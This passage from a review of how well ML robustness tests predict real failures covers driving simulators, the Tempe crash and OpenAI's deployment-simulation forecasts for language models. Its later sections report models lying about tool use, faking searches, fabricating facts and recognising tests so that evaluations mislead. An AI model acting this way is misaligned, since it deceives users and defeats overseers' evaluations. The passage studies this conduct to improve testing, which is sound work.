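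The most worrying exception comes from Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models have to recognise breast cancer in samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on the new one. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and accuracy on the training hospitals doesn't show which models depend on those differences.

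Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when noisy data is combined with irrelevant input features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse on shifted data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) reports spurious predictions of performance under shift for models trained on tables with uncurated text embeddings.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

To find the line, a tester needs labels for the shifted data, and with those labels the tester could simply measure accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. They counted how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and position. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

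1. The tester runs several networks on familiar, labelled data and on new, unlabelled data.
2. For each pair of networks, the tester calculates the share of matching answers on each dataset.
3. The tester converts these shares with Φ⁻¹ and fits a line to them.
4. The tester uses this line to convert each network's accuracy on the familiar data into an estimate for the new data.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has a converted accuracy of 0.706, so its estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 is Φ(0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274), or about 66%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 64%.

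Baek and colleagues' other method also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the new data. The table shows how well both lines fit and the average error of this method's estimates.

| New data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
| Artificial snow on CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.3 points |
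| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Tissue from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

Testers can tell that the estimate is unreliable if the agreement points are scattered, as they were for the new hospital. But this check can miss inaccurate estimates. On CIFAR-10.2, another set of newly collected photographs, both lines fitted almost perfectly but had different slopes, and the average error was 3.9 points.

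Baek and colleagues cannot fully explain why the two lines match. A network's accuracy equals its agreement with a network that is always right, but pairs of poor networks also fit the line. The lines don't match for other kinds of classifier. The method also needs several networks for the same task, although copies saved at different stages of one training run can be enough.

Agreement was much less informative in the tests of language models, where contradictions between a model's answers hardly helped testers find the questions it got wrong. Baek and colleagues estimate only the total share of errors, which doesn't require identifying the wrong answers.

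A simpler idea is to measure how different the new data are and expect more errors when the difference is large. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) points out that this can cause false alarms. In its experiments on records of income and hospital readmissions, the data changed but accuracy did not fall.

### Newer and larger models

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) still tests on ImageNet-C, at its highest severity, and adds ImageNet-R and other natural test sets because they cover a different kind of robustness. The two kinds of robustness still differ in newer networks. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers trained in several ways and found that their ranking on natural test sets did not hold on ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence, because two of the training methods had only one ImageNet-C run each.

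Large-scale pretraining raises accuracy, but artificial tests can exaggerate the benefit. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a small network's average score by 19 points on datasets with controlled changes and by eight points on real-world ones. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) cites EarthShift, a test of eight large satellite-image models on new places, sensors and periods. All eight performed roughly 15% to 20% worse, and pretraining on satellite images made models no more robust than pretraining on ordinary photographs.

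The best recent evidence in favour of artificial tests comes from models that answer questions about images. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, didn't average many kinds of damage. They measured how much each model relies on a particular misleading cue. For example, they erase an object from a photograph, leave the things that usually appear with it, and ask whether the object is there. They subtract the model's error rate on questions about unrelated absent objects in the same edited image. The remainder is the model's reliance on context. The predicted error is then

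predicted error = ordinary error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

Which of two models is better can depend on how often the cue misleads. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 8% and a reliance of 40 points, and model B has an ordinary error of 14% and a reliance of 10 points. If the cue misleads on 10% of questions, A is better, with a predicted error of 12% against 15%. If it misleads on 80%, B is better, with 22% against 40%.

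Reliance measured on edited images predicted which models would wrongly report absent objects in unedited photographs. A similar measure for pasted words predicted which models would be fooled by real handwritten stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. That correlation is based on only nine models, but Mohammad and Younis had not used those models to design the measure.

They also registered predictions before testing on new images, where most questions were misleading. On two image collections, choosing a model by the new score instead of by ordinary error reduced its error from 30.4% to 18.8%. The predicted improvement did not occur on a third collection, COCO. The method covers only yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and it needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples from the new setting to calibrate the program that estimates how often the cue misleads.

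The same tests show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. When text pasted on an image said that a visible object was absent, choosing the most confident model gave an error more than 40 points higher than the best model's, because models often stayed confident when the text misled them.

Evidence for language models is more limited. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) sorted questions from three unfamiliar datasets into groups with a known share of correct answers. In three Llama models, the internal representations were more spread out for groups with more correct answers. In one set of results, the 8-billion-parameter model's spread rose from 0.076 at 30% correct to 0.089 at 100%. The 1-billion-parameter model's spread rose only from 0.190 to 0.194, barely more than the measurement error. Since the researchers used labels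 to form the groups, the experiment doesn't show that the spread can predict accuracy on new questions.

None of these newer studies repeats Taori and colleagues' comparison on hundreds of current models. The original paper's correlations may no longer hold, but later work still supports its advice to test on natural data as well. Artificial tests seem most useful when they imitate a specific condition the model will meet, such as snow or misleading text.

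### Natural test sets are also chosen

Researchers select the examples in a dataset of natural changes, and the selection can affect the result. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so the set was much harder for older models than for newer ones.

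Even a careful replication of a dataset can introduce unnoticed selection bias. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later estimate that the fall is 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new photographs were selected.

Taori and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes already common in research, that others probably remain untested, and that fixed datasets may not be enough to judge a model's safety. For example, a tester who had varied only the camera and the year would have called the shopfront classifier robust and missed that its errors doubled in France.

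## Whole-system tests and investigated incidents

Natural test sets still measure a model's performance one input at a time. In a car, the model works alongside sensors, planning software, brakes and perhaps a human driver, any of which can prevent the model's error from causing an accident or make its effects worse. Researchers have therefore compared tests of single images with tests of whole driving systems, and investigators have reconstructed how individual accidents happened.

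### How small errors accumulate

A steering network affects its own future inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the car moves left, and the next camera image shows the road from the new position. Engineers call this a closed loop. A test on recorded images is open-loop, because the network's output doesn't change the next image.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let xₜ be the car's distance from the centre of its lane at step t. At each step, the network corrects a share k of this distance, but a small error e pushes the car sideways:

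xₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · xₜ + e

Suppose e is 2 cm. If the network never corrects the car's position (k = 0), the car is a metre off centre after 50 steps. With k = 0.1, the distance from the centre levels off at e/k, or 20 cm. With k = 0.01, it levels off at 2 metres, and the car is a metre off centre after about 69 steps.

All three networks make the same error when the car is in the centre of the lane. A careful human driver records few images from anywhere else, so testing on those images would give the three networks almost the same score. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, cite earlier work which found that, in practice, two driving networks with similar prediction errors can differ substantially in how well they drive.

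### Recorded images compared with simulated drives

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often the two kinds of test disagree. They tested two steering networks on 50 simulated road scenarios. Both networks came from the Udacity competition that also supplied DeepTest's networks. In the offline test, each network predicted steering angles for a fixed series of images. In the online test, the network steered a simulated car through the same scenario.

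The tests disagreed on 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed the offline test and failed the online test. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) added a third network and used 90 scenarios. It counted an offline result as unsafe if the average error was at least 2.5 degrees, and a simulated drive as unsafe if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane.

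| Network | Safe in both tests | Unsafe only when driving | Unsafe only on fixed images | Unsafe in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline test missed 150 of the 224 unsafe drives, or 67%. A bad offline result was a more reliable warning, since 74 of the 76 scenarios that failed offline also failed online, but the networks drove unsafely in 83% of all scenarios anyway. The scenarios included snow, rain and fog, while the real photographs in the Udacity test set were all taken in sunshine. A network good enough for a real car would fail far less often, and the two tests might then disagree less.

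The 2.5-degree limit also affects the result. Ul Haq and colleagues assumed a car travelling at 30 km/h and a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and if it heads 2.5 degrees off course, it moves about one metre sideways. But if the front wheels stay turned 2.5 degrees too far, the car follows a curve, and a typical family car would move about four metres sideways. The limit may therefore be too lenient. The researchers report that halving it still left many disagreements.

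They also looked for conditions under which a developer could safely skip the online test, such as a straight road or clear weather. They simulated more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks, so a developer couldn't use one network's rules to decide which tests to skip for another.

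### From a simulator to a physical car

A simulated drive only approximates a real one. Ul Haq and colleagues checked their simulator by matching its images with stretches of real road. The average prediction error on simulated and real images differed by less than 0.7 degrees for two of the networks and by 2 degrees for Chauffeur. This shows that the images are reasonably similar for the networks, but not that a real car would leave its lane in the same scenarios.

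Stocco and colleagues tested that with a physical one-sixteenth-scale car and a simulated copy of the car and its track. They trained each of three network designs twice, once on simulator images and once on images from the real track. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. They then had each network drive a lap under each of 19 corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, at five levels of severity. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed.

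The simulated and physical cars got the same score in 58% of the 285 pairs of laps. The physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car in 15%. The total numbers of failures were similar, at 197 laps in the simulator and 206 on the real track. A developer could therefore have estimated the overall failure rate in these tests quite well from the simulator, but could not have predicted which tests would fail. The physical car's failures were also more serious. It left the track and did not recover in 191 laps, compared with 152 for the simulated car.

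Even steering angles were a poor guide to how the car moved. In normal driving, the distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the real track, but the car's position in the lane did. Real images are noisier than simulated ones, and a physical car takes time to respond to a command.

The networks' uncertainty helped to identify tests that they passed in the simulator but failed on the real track. There were 25 such tests among the 86 passed in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off some of a network's neurons and measuring how much its steering angle varied. Repeating only the tests with above-median uncertainty on the track would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and avoided 44 track tests. They chose this measure after finding that the simulated car's position in the lane did not help, so the measure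 still needs checking on new tests.

Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result from corruptions. The researchers added one fixed pattern to every camera image to push the car left or right. In 36 pairs of tests, the outcome was never worse on the physical car than in the simulator, and in 16 it was less severe. Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 attacked laps in the simulator and none on the real track.

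One kind of attack and 36 pairs of tests are too little evidence for Stocco and colleagues' conclusion that developers can reliably test attacks in a simulator alone. The program also added the pattern to the digital image, so the experiment doesn't show how well a simulator predicts the effect of a sticker or a painted sign.

A later experiment separated errors in sensing from errors in movement. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems using a small car with a camera and a lidar sensor, which measures distance with light. One system was a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other used lidar to find obstacles and separate software to plan a route around them.

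The researchers ran each system on a real track and in a simulator. They also ran the physical car with only simulated sensor data and, in a setup called mixed reality, with real sensor data plus virtual objects. The table shows how many runs ended with the car colliding or leaving its lane.

| System and course | Real track | Simulator | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
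| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the camera system failed on a course that the real car completed every time, and the lidar system passed on a course where the real car failed half its runs. To find out why the lidar results differed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the earlier failures had come from detecting obstacles. They had not appeared in simulation because the simulated lidar data were too clean.

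With samples this small, chance would put all four failures in the same group of eight about 8% of the time, even if the lidar system's true failure rate were the same in both settings. The cause is more certain than the rate, because correcting the obstacle positions removed every failure. Mixed reality matched the real results best, but it requires a physical car and a track, so it saves less time and money than a simulator.

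Making a simulator more realistic doesn't guarantee that a simulated car will pass and fail the same tests as a real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. About three-quarters proposed ways to reduce it, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor data quality and the car's behaviour. Even those measurements don't establish which differences change whether a test passes. A car maker that makes simulated snow more realistic still has to check whether the same drives fail on a real road.

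### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Incident investigators start from a known failure and work backwards to its causes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data and a video of the operator.

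According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the system classified her as several objects in turn. *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the system restarted its tracking each time the classification changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The table combines the NTSB's times with those in *Blind Spot*.

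| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman while the car is travelling at about 72 km/h |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her, treating her as stationary |
| Just under 1.5 | It identifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and drops the plan |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the operator that it is slowing down |
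| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at about 63 km/h |

The system detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 72 km/h, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road can stop it in about 30 metres. But by the time the system identified the collision risk, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its design allowed. The design also ruled out emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable collision, and relied on the operator to intervene instead.

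Of the three kinds of test, a consistency check is the most likely to have revealed the classification problem. A tester could require that an object keep the same label from one camera frame to the next, or at least that the system keep its record of the object's movement when the label changes. But the tester would have needed a recording of a similar scene, and a system may be right to change a label as it gets closer and detects more detail. A system that labelled the woman "unknown object" throughout would have met the first requirement but might still have hit her.

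With an adversarial attack, a tester would probably have found small image changes that altered the classification. Such attacks succeed against almost any undefended network, so the result would not have distinguished this system from a safer one. The tester would also have had to examine the tracking software to discover that a change of label erased the woman's recorded movement.

Neuron coverage might have shown a gap if the test suite contained no people pushing bicycles across a road, but the tester would have had to work out what the inactive neurons responded to. A coverage score also does not measure how the system uses a network's outputs, and in this case the fault led to a death partly through the loss of tracking and the limits on braking.

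A whole-system test of the same scene could have revealed the full sequence if it reproduced the changing labels. A simulator that gave the planning software the woman's true position would have hidden the problem, just as clean lidar data hid the obstacle errors in the 2025 experiment.

The NTSB attributes the crash mainly to the operator, who was distracted by her phone and failed to watch the road. It also blames Uber for assessing risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. The company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the safety drivers in each car to one, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these decisions.

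Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. At the car's speed, it would have been about 80 metres from her. This is the company's own claim about a scene its developers already knew, so it is weak evidence that the new software would handle other unexpected scenes.

### What a crash investigation can establish

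The Tempe investigation shows that a detected pedestrian can still be hit when classification, tracking, braking and supervision fail together. It also gives testers specific conditions to reproduce. But a single crash doesn't show how often such failures occur. The crash report could be the same whether the death rate was one per million kilometres or one per hundred million.

Investigators also choose cases by their consequences. If the system had changed a pedestrian's label five times but she had crossed the road safely, nobody would have opened an investigation. To find out how dangerous such label changes are, a researcher would need records of harmless encounters as well as crashes.

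Judging a consistency check also requires knowing how often it flags harmless encounters. Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians and hits one, and the check flags that encounter. If it also flags 2% of the harmless encounters, it produces about 20,000 false alarms for the one real warning. The check would look perfect to someone who saw only the crash report. A developer could still use it to find scenes worth replaying in a simulator, but not to predict which encounters will end in a crash.

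Crash reports do not provide a fair comparison between models either, because one company may drive mostly at night, use a less attentive operator or disclose more of its failures. Without knowing the models' robustness scores and how much each one drove, nobody can tell whether the model with the better score caused fewer accidents.

### What attackers do in practice

How often security failures occur also depends on how attackers behave, the subject of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a position paper by Giovanni Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the paper brought together researchers from universities and industry, who could not identify any attacker using gradients to craft attacks outside research.

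In network intrusion detection, where a model looks for signs of a break-in in network traffic, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient-based attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that an outsider usually cannot see the model's gradients or send it test inputs freely. The measurements the model uses also depend on each other. For example, an attacker can't change the number of packets in a connection without also affecting its total size or duration.

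Attackers also face different limits from those in a robustness test. They have to get past the whole system rather than a model on its own, but they don't have to keep their changes invisible, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign, without any access to the car's camera or software. A robust accuracy of 74% at a budget of 8/255 doesn't measure resistance to this attack.

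Published lists of attacks can make sophisticated methods seem more common among criminals than they are if they count research demonstrations as incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were demonstrations by academics who had attacked realistic or even commercial systems without malicious intent. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible but don't show how often criminals use it.

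The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. No one can investigate an attack that goes undetected, and a company that finds an altered file may not be able to tell how the attacker chose the changes. Attackers who can't see a model's gradients can use those of a similar model instead.

An attacker doesn't need gradients to search thoroughly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use fuzzing instead, although the search may take longer.

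Attackers have little reason to use a harder method while an easier one works. If a company blocks the simple changes, its more capable attackers may switch to stronger searches, so the improved detector may face stronger attacks than those on record. A gradient-based test can reveal in advance some of the weaknesses those attacks would exploit.

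## Forecasts checked against deployed language models

The most direct way to establish predictive validity is to forecast a model's failures and compare the forecast with what happens in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models behind ChatGPT. They used conversations with four GPT-5 series models, released between August 2025 and March 2026, to forecast how often the three newest would misbehave.

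### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and adds any it finds to a list.
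4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks the new model's replies in real conversations.

If the grader flags 40 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The forecast is exactly right if the grader later flags 140 of 700,000 real replies.

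The study used about 1.3 million conversations, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the other models. It left out business customers, programs that call the models directly and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task.

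The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how users would respond to that reply. This resembles the open-loop driving tests, in which a network's steering doesn't change the next image. But in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts when it releases a model, but the prompts cover only nine of the 20 categories.

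### Did misbehaviour rise or fall as predicted?

Those nine categories had 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold over the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of them correctly (92%), while the difficult prompts predicted seven correctly (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large correctly.

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. Three concern extremist content, which the difficult prompts did not elicit from any model, so each comparison was a tie at 0.0%. Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong. The other two cases concern help with violent crime. Without the three ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven.

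The simulation had no advantage for smaller changes. It correctly predicted eight of the 14 changes below 1.5-fold, while forecasts based on the difficult prompts were right for nine. Only four of the 13 large changes come from GPT-5.4, the one model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The other nine come from retrospective analyses.

The simulation could underestimate a change even when it got the direction right. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hateful replies rose from 12.2 to 20.2 per 100,000 in the simulation, but from 11.4 to 38.0 in real conversations.

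### How close were the forecast rates?

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Category | No change from GPT-5.2 | Simulation | Difficult prompts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
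| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | Not covered | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | Not covered | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | Not covered | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

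Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are always much more common than others, so any forecast that predicts a much higher rate for fabricated facts than for extremism will score well. The correlation calculated from the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4 alone is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

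The main statistical test therefore compared the simulation with the assumption of no change. For a forecast rate p and an observed rate q, the score was

loss = −(q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p))

The loss is lowest when p equals q. An error adds more to the loss if the behaviour is common, so doubling a rate of 300 per 100,000 adds far more than doubling a rate of 3 per 100,000. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66) because its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success on lying about tools.

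A forecast that assumes no change is hard to beat when rates change little. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than this forecast in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed less than 1.5-fold, but in eight of the other 11. Both results matter because a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

The simulation did better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers converted the prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so the conversion rather than the prompts may have caused some of the poor forecasts.

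These tests were also less strict than a forecast made entirely before release. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two mistakes, one of which had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. With the original forecasts, the advantage over difficult prompts was not significant (p = 0.13). The researchers acknowledge that the final result does not count as confirmation.

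### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users write different messages to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Apart from chance, any difference from the observed rate must then come from the simulation.

Suppose the observed rate is 40 per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and replaying GPT-5.2's gives 15. The simulation makes the rate four times too low, and using the older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the final forecast of 15 is about 2.7 times too low. The two errors partly cancel, as they did for some of the real categories.

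The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main problem was a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed the mismatch, but whether this improves the forecasts will be clear only after another release.

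The observed rate also changes over time. In many categories, it varied more from week to week under one model than between models, partly because OpenAI changed the models' instructions during this time. Using more recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

Simulation is harder when a model works as an agent, using tools to edit files or run programs. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, another language model imitated the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

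A third model tried to tell real and simulated work apart. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% when the simulation had none of this extra information. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were also similar to its real ones. The study gives forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but does not compare them with its later behaviour.

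OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a forecast, so it can't be used to judge the method's predictive validity until someone compares it with Astra's behaviour in use.

### A developer grading its own models

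OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grader's instructions and supplied the conversations for a study of its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat the main comparison because the conversations are private. In the study's favour, it reports results that count against its method, including a correction that raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66 for the comparison with a no-change baseline.

Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both sets of replies, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 will match an observed rate of 100 per 100,000, although the true rate is 200. The comparison shows how well the simulation predicts what the grader will flag, but not whether the grader is right, which is the oracle problem again.

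For the categories of dishonesty, the grader also reads the reasoning the model writes before answering, which it needs to judge, for example, whether the model knew that a statement was false. The method may therefore work less well for models whose reasoning is less informative. OpenAI states in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 2.9 per 100,000 replies. That limit is almost seven times as high as the rule of three would give for 700,000 replies, because they assume only that the audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The evidence for this assumption is limited. The audit detected calculator hacking when they ran it on a simulation of the earlier GPT-5.1, but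 this was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

### Why difficult prompts forecast poorly

A set of difficult prompts overrepresents situations in which earlier models failed, so it can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one message in 1,000 is difficult. Model A fails on 10% of difficult messages and 0.01% of ordinary ones, while model B fails on 5% and 0.03%. B looks twice as safe on the difficult prompts. But in use, A fails about 20 times per 100,000 messages and B about 35 times, because nearly all messages are ordinary.

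The results for GPT-5.4 show similar mismatches. Its failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, but the observed failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. For violent crime, its prompt failure rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9%, while the observed rate fell by more than a third. A new model can handle the prompts that earlier models failed on and still fail on others.

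A developer also cannot tell how often a model will fail in use directly from its failure rate on the difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the difficult prompts about hate, almost 150 times the rate of 39 per 100,000 observed in use. The prompts may still be useful for finding out whether a model can fail at all in rare and serious situations.

Of the scores in the study, Challenging Prompts is the closest to an attack success rate, but it uses a fixed set of prompts rather than searching for attacks against each new model as the attack contests do. The study did not test neuron coverage or consistency scores.

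### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 replies when it detects no test, and never misbehaves when it detects one. If it detects 99% of test prompts, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 100,000. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in deployment is 95 in 100,000.

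Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised tests by giving it complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The conventional tests included coding tasks, a mathematics competition, and tests for deception and cheating. GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each group of these as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones.

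Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py", explain much of this. These figures show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so while working or changes its behaviour.

In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how others might check or score its work, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of test cases and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

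A model's recognition that it is being tested can change the result. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not treat GPT-6 Astra's low misbehaviour rates as substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests.

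Recognition probably doesn't explain the 54% for Challenging Prompts. Those prompts come from real conversations, so they should contain few of the usual clues. Williams and colleagues did not include them in the recognition experiment. The more likely cause is that the prompts are an unrepresentative selection.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can replay public conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations, and compiled one million of them into a dataset called WildChat. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT.

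The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing but not reliable enough for choosing a model.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and observed rates. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. The errors were roughly 37 times as large in six categories involving tool use and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so it includes few long or tool-based tasks.

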